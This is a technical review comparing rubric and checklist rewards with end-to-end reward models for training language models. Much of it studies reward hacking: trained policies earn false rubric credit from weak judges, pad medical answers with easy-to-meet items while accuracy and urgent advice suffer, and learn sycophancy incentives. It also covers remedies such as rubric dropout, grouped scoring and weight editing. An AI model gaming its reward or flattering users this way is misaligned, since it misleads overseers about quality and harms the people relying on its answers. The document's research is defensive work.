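Choosing the better of two responses is useful only if it helps train a better policy. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models by the policies they produced. Every policy started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and was trained by direct preference optimization on prompts from the same collection of real conversations. Only the source of the preference labels differed.

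For the checklist method, a 72-billion-parameter model used responses of varying quality to each prompt to list the ways a response could fail, then turned these into weighted yes-or-no questions. The same model scored each response from 0 to 100 on each question, taking the average of 25 scores. A short program also checked requirements such as the use of a certain word. The researchers added one question to every list, about whether the response addressed the request directly and in a suitable tone.

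The first three benchmarks below test whether a policy follows explicit instructions, and the other two test general helpfulness. The AlpacaEval scores include a correction for length.

| Source of labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, end-to-end, 27B | 76.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
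| ArmoRM, 19 components, 8B | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge, four fixed components | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| 72B judge, checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Only the checklist improved the policy on all five benchmarks. However, the paper's title is too broad, because the end-to-end Skywork model from 2024 produced better results on both tests of general helpfulness, including a 4.4-point lead on AlpacaEval.

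The comparison between the checklist and a single overall score is more informative because both used the same judge. The checklist was better by 3 to 8 points on every benchmark, but it used several times as much computation because the judge scored each question separately. Grading all the responses took about four days on eight high-end processors. Using five attempts per score instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept much of the benefit.

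Accuracy on RewardBench did not predict these results. The checklist scores were less accurate than ArmoRM in three of RewardBench's four categories, including safety, where they reached 71.4 percent and ArmoRM reached 90.5 percent. Yet the policy trained with the checklist scores did better than the one trained with ArmoRM on four of the five benchmarks. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that their method is not a substitute for safety training.

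Gunjal and colleagues also kept the judge fixed, using GPT-4o-mini both with and without rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Compared with training on overall scores from 1 to 10, the best rubric method improved results by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA, in relative terms. HealthBench grades responses with rubrics, so it may favor policies that learned from rubrics. GPQA is multiple choice, so it avoids this problem, but the gain there was much smaller.

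In a separate experiment, they trained on some of HealthBench's prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge received | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| The response only | 23.9 |
| The response and a reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written by GPT-4o-mini without a reference answer | 32.7 |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |
| A rubric written by o3-mini from a reference answer | 35.9 |

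In the third row, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the rubric and judged the responses. Its own criteria raised the score by 8.8 points, so the improvement did not require knowledge from a stronger model. Much of the gain also appeared when the judge had a reference answer and no rubric. With a different set of medical training questions, rubrics helped all four judges tested, but by only 0.1 to 4.7 points.

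Jia and colleagues ran a larger test with a 235-billion-parameter policy. They replaced an end-to-end reward model with OpenRS and kept the starting policy and training data the same. The average over five benchmarks rose from 68.4 to 71.3. Most of the gain came from JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. Scores on the other four rose by about one point on average, although EQ-Bench fell by one point. OpenRS also needed a lot of computation, with its judge using 128 processors and taking up 45 percent of the training time.

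### Separating the criteria from the judge

A rubric system usually differs from an end-to-end reward model in more ways than factoring, which strictly means scoring parts separately and adding up the scores. Its judge may also be larger, may receive both responses together, and may write out its reasoning before giving a score.

Go and colleagues also asked the unmodified Flan-T5 only how helpful each response was. This single score achieved a win rate of 0.707 on HH-RLHF, compared with 0.588 for the end-to-end model and 0.742 for all 14 features. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from prompting a general language model instead of training one on a small dataset. The remaining 0.035, which came from splitting the judgment into features, is about the size of the standard error. Go and colleagues suggest that their dataset was too small for the end-to-end model, while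 the prompted model could draw on its earlier training.

Reasoning can also account for large gains. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that the JudgeBench accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, rose from 74.8 percent at low effort to 86.2 percent at high effort. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, so a judge can often work out the answer before comparing the responses. An end-to-end reward model cannot write out any reasoning. This may be why OpenRS beat the end-to-end model with the same base by 16 points on JudgeBench but lost to it on RewardBench 2.

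Writing out reasons does not always help, though. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one model to explain its choice the way their annotators had, and it scored 88.1 percent on RewardBench. The same base model scored 90.0 percent when trained only to name the better response. They had fewer than 7,000 training pairs, and models since trained to reason through reinforcement learning may behave differently.

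CDRRM (Liu, Yang and colleagues) compared three versions of a Qwen3-8B judge. The judge averaged 76.4 percent with no rubric, 79.0 percent with criteria that a model wrote in one step, and 85.8 percent with criteria based on a detailed comparison of the two responses. The large second gain is hard to attribute to factoring, because the model that writes such comparison-based criteria has already done most of the judging. In one example, a response stopped mid-sentence, and one of the criteria required an answer that was not cut off.

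OpenRS also scored higher when its judge saw the responses before writing criteria. With the 235-billion-parameter judge, it scored 86.2 on RewardBench 2 when the judge wrote criteria from the prompt alone, 88.9 when the judge also saw both responses, and 90.7 when the judge listed their differences first.

Specific criteria helped more consistently than fixed lists. In HelpSteer2-Preference, five fixed components were no better than one, and in the checklist study, four fixed components did worse than an overall score on two of five benchmarks. Gunjal and colleagues found that four generic criteria applied to every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

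In their best method, the judge read the whole rubric and returned one overall score, so the method was not strictly factored. It did better overall than scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results. The rubric's importance labels made little difference, with policies scoring 37.2 percent with them and 38.8 percent without.

A developer who wants only a more accurate reward can therefore give a judge specific criteria and ask for a single number. But how much each criterion counts then depends on the judge, and the developer has no weights to read or edit.

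## How trained policies exploit rubrics

Most of the rubric-trained policies in these comparisons improved, but each score was measured at one point in training. If training continues, a policy can learn to raise its rubric score without writing better answers. The judge may give an answer credit for criteria it does not meet. The rubric may omit something that matters, so the score does not fall when that quality gets worse. Or an answer may miss the most important criterion and make up the points on easier ones. These three problems often occur together, but they need different remedies: a better judge, a better list of criteria and a better way of combining the scores.

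### Credit for criteria that an answer does not meet

Anas Mahmoud and colleagues measured false credit in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, or GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with stronger judges about 92 percent of the time before training. A panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same rubrics, but its verdicts did not affect training.

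Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

A new credit is a criterion that the training judge marks as met now but did not at the previous check.

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39 to 65 percent |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15 and 21 percent |
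| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63 to 75 percent |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 19 and 28 percent |

The rate can rise because the policy earns more false credits or fewer genuine ones. Both probably happened with the weak judge, since the training score kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. HealthBench scores support the panel's verdicts. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 percent by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge scored 31.6 percent at step 450.

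The rates for the strong judge are harder to interpret because some of the 15 to 21 percent may be the panel's mistakes. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain why the training judge went wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and sorted the explanations into three types. The table gives an illustrative example of each.

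| What the judge accepts | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | 36.0 | The criterion requires warnings about bleeding and infection, and the answer mentions only bleeding |
| Something implied but not stated | 34.6 | The criterion requires advice to stop a drug, and the answer only lists the drug's dangers |
| The right topic without the right claim | 29.4 | The criterion requires a specific cause of anemia in pregnancy, and the answer says only that blood changes in pregnancy |

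GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but each of the three types made up nearly the same share of the false credits from both judges. A developer could probably prevent some of these errors with either judge by splitting compound criteria and stating exactly what an answer must include.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether a judge's verdict depends on the required content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, deleting everything that met the criterion in question and leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 deleted the generic statements instead, the judges still gave credit in 93.1 and 95.0 percent of cases, respectively. In one example, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent procedure,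 and the rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer said only that guidelines differ by region, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

One false credit can make training reinforce an answer it should discourage. Suppose four answers to a question score 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The second is above the average of 0.55, so GRPO reinforces it. If 0.1 of its score is a false credit, its correct score is 0.5 and the correct average is 0.525, so GRPO should have discouraged it.

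Fan and Yoon have the judge give each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it, and count only the lowest. Their full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, by 6 to 20 points over GRPO with a fixed judge. The method also revises the rubrics during training and adds a separate reward for including relevant facts, so the three scores may account for only part of the gain.

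### A warning sign that needs no judge

Running three strong judges throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a cheaper check, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those answers with and without the rubric:

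gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap is normally negative because the policy was given the rubric when it wrote the answers. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's answers to ordinary questions become more like the ones it writes when given the rubric.

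The check works because a policy that can see the rubric follows it well. On medical questions, the panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 with the rubric in view and 0.25 without it. Across the four main training runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and in every run the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, both peaked well before the end of training, while the training score kept rising until the end or close to it. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training.

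However, the gap compares the policy only with a version of itself that follows the rubric, so it cannot detect an incomplete rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until late in training, yet the trained policy was worse in ways the rubric hardly measured.

### What the rubric leaves out

Using the rubric, the panel preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8 percent of medical questions. The same three models then compared the answers without the rubric, and preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

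| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it may have made the trained policy lose more often.

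Mahmoud and colleagues link the decline to what the rubrics rewarded. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 8.6 percent was for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of "include" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Criteria for safety disclaimers had the largest increase, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent.

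Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. As answers to a question met more "include" criteria, they made more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion that were false hardly changed. The policy may therefore have become less accurate overall mainly because it made more claims, not because each claim was less reliable.

HealthBench's criteria are less one-sided, with 22.5 percent of the weight on things to avoid. When the researchers repeated the analysis on HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. This fits their explanation, but the evidence is correlational because they did not change the balance of the criteria and retrain.

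### A theorem about omitted attributes

A mathematical result describes what can happen when an objective omits something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, represent the state of the world by L attributes and make these assumptions:

- A person's utility, U(s), is continuous and increases with every attribute of the state s.
- Resources are limited. A state is possible only if its cost satisfies C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also increases with every attribute.
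- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The system optimizes a proxy that is continuous, increases with each of J listed attributes and ignores the others, where J is smaller than L.
- Optimization continues until the proxy approaches the highest value it can have.

Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles on one state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound. Otherwise the system could still increase the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a listed one.

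This is not always harmful, because the gains on the listed attributes may be worth more than the losses. The main theorem gives the condition under which harm has no limit. Take any level of utility u, however low. Optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound. This is true if and only if, for every u, the set

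{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which means closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must make the state either too costly or worse than u.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a small example to show why the lower bound on each attribute matters. Utility is x + y, possible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. If neither attribute can fall below zero, maximizing x gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of 4.25. This is lower than the utility of 6 at a starting point of (3, 3), but higher than the utility of 4 at (2, 2). If y could fall to −5, x would rise only to 4.32 and utility would end at −0.68.

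Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a minimum, although optimizing a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes requiring instead that some omitted attribute start above its minimum, and that the starting state be better than any possible state in which that attribute is at its minimum. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than at the start.

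The medical results partly fit this theory. The rubrics rewarded completeness heavily, and it improved. They hardly rewarded conciseness, which fell the most. But the ratings have a minimum of 1, so Neth's condition fits them better than the main theorem does. Conciseness ended at 2.80, above that minimum, because training stopped long before the limit that both theoretical results describe. The rubrics also gave correctness a small weight rather than omitting it, and the theorem does not cover that case.

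The theorem also assumes that the listed attributes are measured perfectly, so it does not apply to false credit, but it can be applied to an end-to-end reward that ignores something people value, because the proof does not require the listed attributes to have names.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either preventing the system from changing attributes that the proxy omits or updating the proxy as the trade-offs change. The KL penalty is a crude version of the first remedy because it limits all changes, good and bad. Neth objects that the second requires people to measure every attribute at some point, but they use proxies because they often cannot do so.

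### When easy criteria outweigh a critical one

A complete rubric and an accurate judge can still reward the wrong answer if the scores are just added up. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has ten criteria of equal weight, and the critical one is advice to call an ambulance. Answer A gives this advice and meets five other criteria, so it scores 0.6. Answer B leaves out the advice but meets eight of the other nine criteria, so it scores higher, at 0.8.

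*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* studies this problem by training the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions. It reports two scores based on HealthBench criteria. Coverage measures how well an answer meets detailed criteria for each case, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness measures how well it meets criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training did not use, such as whether it states an emergency referral clearly. Training on a weighted sum of the training criteria raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever," the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

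A developer can see this incentive before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and paraphrasing alone changed it by about one point.

Their method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as the phases of a medical consultation. A group earns its full weight if the answer meets every criterion in it, and nothing otherwise:

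reward = Σ_k W_k · (1 if every criterion in group k is met, otherwise 0) / Σ_k W_k

where W_k is the total weight of the criteria in group k. In the chest pain example, suppose the groups are urgency (the ambulance advice and two other criteria), tests (three criteria) and home care (four criteria).

| Answer | Criteria missed | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All four on home care | 0.6 | 0.6 |
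| B | Ambulance, one on tests | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | Ambulance, one other on urgency | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Grouping puts A ahead of B, but C still beats A because both of C's failures are in the same group and it earns full weight for the other two groups. The group scores are added together, so a high score in one group can offset a low score in another.

Grouping also changes which improvements are worth making. In a weighted sum, raising the probability of meeting criterion i always pays at the rate w_i / Σw. With groups, if the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, the rate is

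∂E[reward] / ∂p_i = (W_k / Σ_l W_l) · Π_{j≠i} p_j

where p_i is the probability of meeting criterion i, and the product covers the other criteria in its group. For the ambulance advice, the rate in a weighted sum is 0.1. With groups, it is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.24, if the policy meets each of the other two urgency criteria 90 percent of the time. It is only 0.03 if the policy meets each of them 30 percent of the time. Within a group, the incentive is strongest for the criterion that the policy meets least often, which is useful when the critical criterion is also the hardest.

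ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. The formulas are idealized, because the judge actually reads a description of the whole group and gives one verdict. The table shows results with several rewards.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
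| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42 percent shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Whole list, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness and increased coverage. Changing the weights or shortening the answers hardly helped, but asking the judge for one score for the whole list worked as well as grouping the criteria. The gain may therefore come from not scoring each criterion separately, rather than from requiring several criteria to be met together. A developer who wants to inspect the reward still has a reason to prefer groups, because each group has its own verdict.

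Appropriateness remained 17.3 points below the untrained model, and ProRubric's answers were still about three times as long. The researchers attribute this to scores still being added across groups. Omissions from the rubrics probably also contributed, because the original rubrics had no criterion against burying urgent advice. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline in quality to such omissions, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the scores. The two explanations are compatible, since a policy can fill an answer with material that earns easy points only if the rubric does not penalize the extra material.

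The damage also depends on the subject. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Medical rubrics often reward a response for mentioning an item, which is easy, while many science criteria require a derivation.

### Scoring a different part of the rubric at each step

A policy can also exploit a rubric because meeting the same criteria earns the same reward at every step. If bulleted summaries satisfy "well organized" on every prompt, training keeps reinforcing them. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly remove a share of the criteria at each training step and calculate the reward from the rest. All answers to a prompt are scored with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

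On average, this only multiplies each answer's advantage, before GRPO normalizes it, by 1 − f. What changes is the variance:

variance = f(1 − f) · Σ_k w_k² · δ_k²

where δ_k is the difference between the answer's result on criterion k and the average result for its group. Suppose all weights are 1 and half the criteria are removed. An answer that leads by 1 on a single criterion has a variance of 0.25, while one that leads by 0.1 on each of ten criteria has a variance of 0.025. The training signal is therefore less reliable for an answer that depends on one criterion than for one that is better in many ways. The researchers offer this as an intuition and have not established that it explains their results.

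GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen3-8B's outputs during training, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, provided a gold score on separate benchmarks. The late scores below are averages over training steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30 percent | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
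| About 50 percent | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout, which here removed half the criteria, raised the gold score late in training by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, with little effect on the peak. A developer who could stop training at the peak would therefore gain little from dropout, but finding the peak requires a gold judge, which here cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Even with dropout, the gold score in science fell 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without it.

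Removing 60 percent of the criteria in medicine gave slightly worse results than removing none. A method that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most also did worse than the unmodified rubric. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

Random removal is less effective when criteria overlap. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, both disappear only 25 percent of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tested removing similar criteria together, which raised the gold score further at every model size. Neither version can make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

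### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor tries to find omissions before the policy can exploit them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give an illustration in which the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia therefore gets full marks. Their method searches for such answers in up to seven rounds:

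1. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate model confirms the defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The judge checks that the answer now fails at least one criterion, and a review model checks that the other valid criteria are still in place.

To test the rubrics, the researchers had a judge use them to choose the better of two responses. Average accuracy over nine test sets was 77.1 percent, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one step and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7 percent when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a flawed answer. The rubrics hardly grew longer, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

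Policies trained with RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models, but their advantage varied a lot. On AlpacaEval, corrected for length, RubricArmor raised the smallest model's win rate from 15.6 to 24.3 percent, compared with 22.8 percent for the best competing method. It raised Qwen3-4B's win rate only from 40.0 to 42.4 percent, compared with 41.7 percent for one-step rubrics.

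Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not track a gold score during training, so their evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking is indirect. An attack also counts as successful only if the flawed answer gets full marks, which would exclude the chest pain answer that scores 0.8 without mentioning an ambulance. Because RubricArmor's rewards still add up criteria with equal weights, a developer would need to combine it with a different way of aggregating the scores.

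### Comparison with end-to-end rewards

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rises and then falls as a policy optimizes an end-to-end reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with rubrics. In medicine, the gold score peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent.

A rubric makes the cause easier to find, because a developer can compare two judges one criterion at a time. At the end of the science runs, training with the full rubric produced answers that met 41.9 percent of the criteria requiring a comparison, while training with dropout produced answers that met 55.9 percent. The figures for criteria requiring an example were closer, at 59.5 and 63.4 percent. With an end-to-end reward, the developer would see a lower total but not which qualities had suffered. A developer can also read a rubric before training and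 notice that it hardly penalizes errors, or watch during training for criteria whose scores diverge.

Detecting when exploitation starts is still difficult, because a developer with an ordinary judge does not know its biases in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that a real judge has several biases at once, whose effects are often subtle and hard to separate. They therefore add known biases to a judge so that they can identify when a policy begins to exploit them. They use this setup to explore whether an AI agent can find that moment in training logs.

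A rubric's training score is no better at revealing exploitation than an end-to-end reward, because false credits raise it just as genuine improvements do. Reporting the score for each criterion also can't reveal a problem that no criterion covers. With either design, the developer needs outside evidence, such as a stronger judge or human reviewers, but outside judges can disagree. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two strong models compared science answers without a rubric. One preferred the untrained policy's answer in 1 percent of pairs and the other in 90 percent.

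## Auditing and correcting a learned reward

Outside judges can reveal that a policy has become worse, but someone still has to find and remove the incentive responsible. An overseer (anyone responsible for what a policy learns) has four tasks: seeing what the reward favors, recognizing an unwanted incentive, changing it, and checking that the policy's other behavior has stayed the same. Dividing the reward into named components is supposed to help with all four. The rival view is that an overseer can train an end-to-end reward first and audit it afterwards.

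*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the basic argument for a weighted sum, which is that it shows each criterion's contribution and lets a developer control it through the weight. But a policy trained on an edited reward may not change as intended, because correlated components can counteract the edit or the policy can shift to a behavior that no component covers. Gaebler and colleagues tested whether edits work, using many more components than most earlier studies.

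### A reward with 89 visible weights

Gaebler and colleagues used three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored sets of two to nine responses on the 89 active criteria from Claude's constitution. It then read the whole constitution and ranked each set, by choosing the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. The researchers fitted the weights with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings:

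P(y is chosen next) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

The sum covers the responses still unranked. With two responses left, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Each model produced 800 rankings, which contain about 3,200 such choices, or 36 per weight. The fit used no human preferences, so the weights describe how each model applied the constitution.

The researchers compared the resulting rewards with five existing end-to-end reward models. On harmful requests, the rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with those models about as closely as the models agreed with one another. The reward for GPT-OSS agreed less, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45. Agreement was also lower on the other tasks. Close agreement is only a rough check, because those models may share the faults an overseer wants to remove.

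To test an edit, Gaebler and colleagues changed some of the weights, used the new reward to pick the best response to each prompt from a set of candidates, and fine-tuned the model on those responses. They kept the prompts, candidates and training settings the same, so differences between the policies come from the weights.

### Changing political lean and helpfulness

Two of the criteria measure how fully a response develops conservative and liberal arguments. With g_right and g_left as the two scores, the edited reward was

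r′ = r + (β/2) · σ · (g_right − g_left)

where σ is the standard deviation of the original reward on political questions. At β = 1, an extra point for conservative argument raises the reward by half a standard deviation, and an extra point for liberal argument lowers it by the same amount. The researchers tried values from −3 to 3. They also tried an extreme setting in which the political scores decided the choice and the rest of the reward only broke ties.

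A separate language model judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each answer more. As β rose, all three policies gave more conservative answers, including on seven groups of topics left out of the training data, such as abortion and gun policy. The policies based on Gemma and Qwen covered at least the whole range of political lean found in a collection of existing models.

The second edit raised the weights on four helpfulness criteria and left the weights on harm unchanged. The prompts came from a dataset of harmful requests, and the researchers kept only pairs in which people had judged the more helpful response to be less safe. Policies trained with higher helpfulness weights were more helpful and more harmful, including on types of harm absent from the training data. The choice of prompts built in this trade-off, but the result shows that a developer can choose the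 balance between helpfulness and harm by changing weights, without collecting new preference judgments.

Gaebler and colleagues then varied both edits together to look for side effects. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness. Raising the helpfulness weights mostly preserved the order of the policies from liberal to conservative, but it made some of them more liberal, especially the most conservative versions of Gemma. Some overlap is unsurprising, since judgments about harm often have political content.

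Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable as the weights changed. On instruction following, the Qwen and GPT-OSS policies mostly scored below the untrained models, while the Gemma policies mostly scored above them. Each test had 200 questions, so a score near 80 percent has a margin of error of more than 5 points either way, and a small loss of ability could have gone unnoticed. An overseer could check more thoroughly by scoring the new policy's responses on all 89 criteria and looking for unexpected changes.

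### An incentive for sycophancy

The weights also revealed a problem that nobody had planted. Claude's constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight. Although Gemma had been given the constitution, it tended to rank sycophantic responses higher than their other scores would predict. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

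To correct this, the researchers subtracted a penalty:

r′ = r − β · σ · (g_sycophancy + g_independence)

The second score measures performative independence, moving away from the user's opinion just to seem independent. Without it, the penalty could have taught the policies to contradict users.

Gaebler and colleagues tested each policy by asking it to rate the same text twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. An unbiased policy gives the same rating both times. Larger penalties substantially reduced the average difference between the ratings for all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, and the improvement carried over to written arguments. With strong penalties, the difference was smaller than in the existing models used for comparison, though it did not disappear. Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of the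 remainder to grading errors, because training with even a very large penalty can favor the more sycophantic response if the grader gives it the lower sycophancy score. Averaging several gradings would reduce this error.

A developer can also prevent such incentives when fitting the weights. In another version, the researchers did not allow negative weights on desirable behaviors or positive weights on undesirable ones, but left the weights on the two political criteria unrestricted. For the restricted behaviors, the rankings could then determine how much each one counted but could not reverse its direction. The steering results were similar.

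A single weight can still mislead an overseer. The sycophancy weight shows how the reward changes when only the sycophancy score changes, but a flattering response may also score higher on other criteria, such as engaging with the user's goals. A negative sycophancy weight therefore doesn't guarantee that flattery lowers the overall reward, and leakage between components makes the weights even harder to interpret. The rating test was needed because it measured what the policies did.

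### Gender bias in the labels

Visible weights help only if someone notices the problem. Gaebler and colleagues also tested whether a rubric can block a bias that no overseer has noticed. Given a description of a person, each policy recommended one of two jobs. Women made up at least 90 percent of the workers in one job and at most 10 percent in the other. Initially, 52 to 58 percent of the preference labels favored the job that matched the gender stereotype. The researchers then flipped each remaining label toward the stereotype with probability q, which ranged from 0 to 1, so at q = 1 every label was stereotypical.

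They fitted rubric rewards and five end-to-end reward models to these labels and trained policies on the responses each reward selected. As q rose, the policies trained with end-to-end rewards made substantially more stereotypical job recommendations. They also made more stereotypical movie recommendations, which the training data did not include. The policies trained with rubric rewards changed little, even when the weights could be positive or negative.

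The rubric's discrimination criterion measures how much a recommendation changes when the person's identity is hidden. A change toward the stereotype gets the same score as an equally large change away from it. The weight fitted to this criterion can therefore reward or penalize unequal treatment in general, but it cannot favor treatment that matches the stereotype. The learned reward could favor such treatment only through other criteria that correlate with it.

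However, the two designs learned from different data. The researchers fine-tuned the end-to-end models on 400 pairs, all about jobs. They fitted the rubric rewards on 200 of those pairs and 600 unaltered rankings from the other tasks, so job labels made up only about 6 percent of the choices in the rubric rewards' data. Some of the rubric's advantage may therefore come from the unaltered rankings, which limited how far the weights moved.

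### Why a rubric passes on less bias

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, made a cleaner comparison because both designs learned from the same labels. They used 1,112 applications to a master's program, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct, then added a known bias by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points.

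One set of models predicted the biased scores from ordinary text embeddings of the applications. The other used a rubric embedding, a list of scores on 396 criteria that the researchers developed with the admissions staff. Neither set of inputs explicitly included the applicant's gender.

To measure bias, Isley and colleagues made a male and a female version of each application by changing the name, pronouns and similar details, and compared the predictions. If the added bias depends only on gender, the average gap between the two versions is

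gap = gap with unbiased labels + 2b · D

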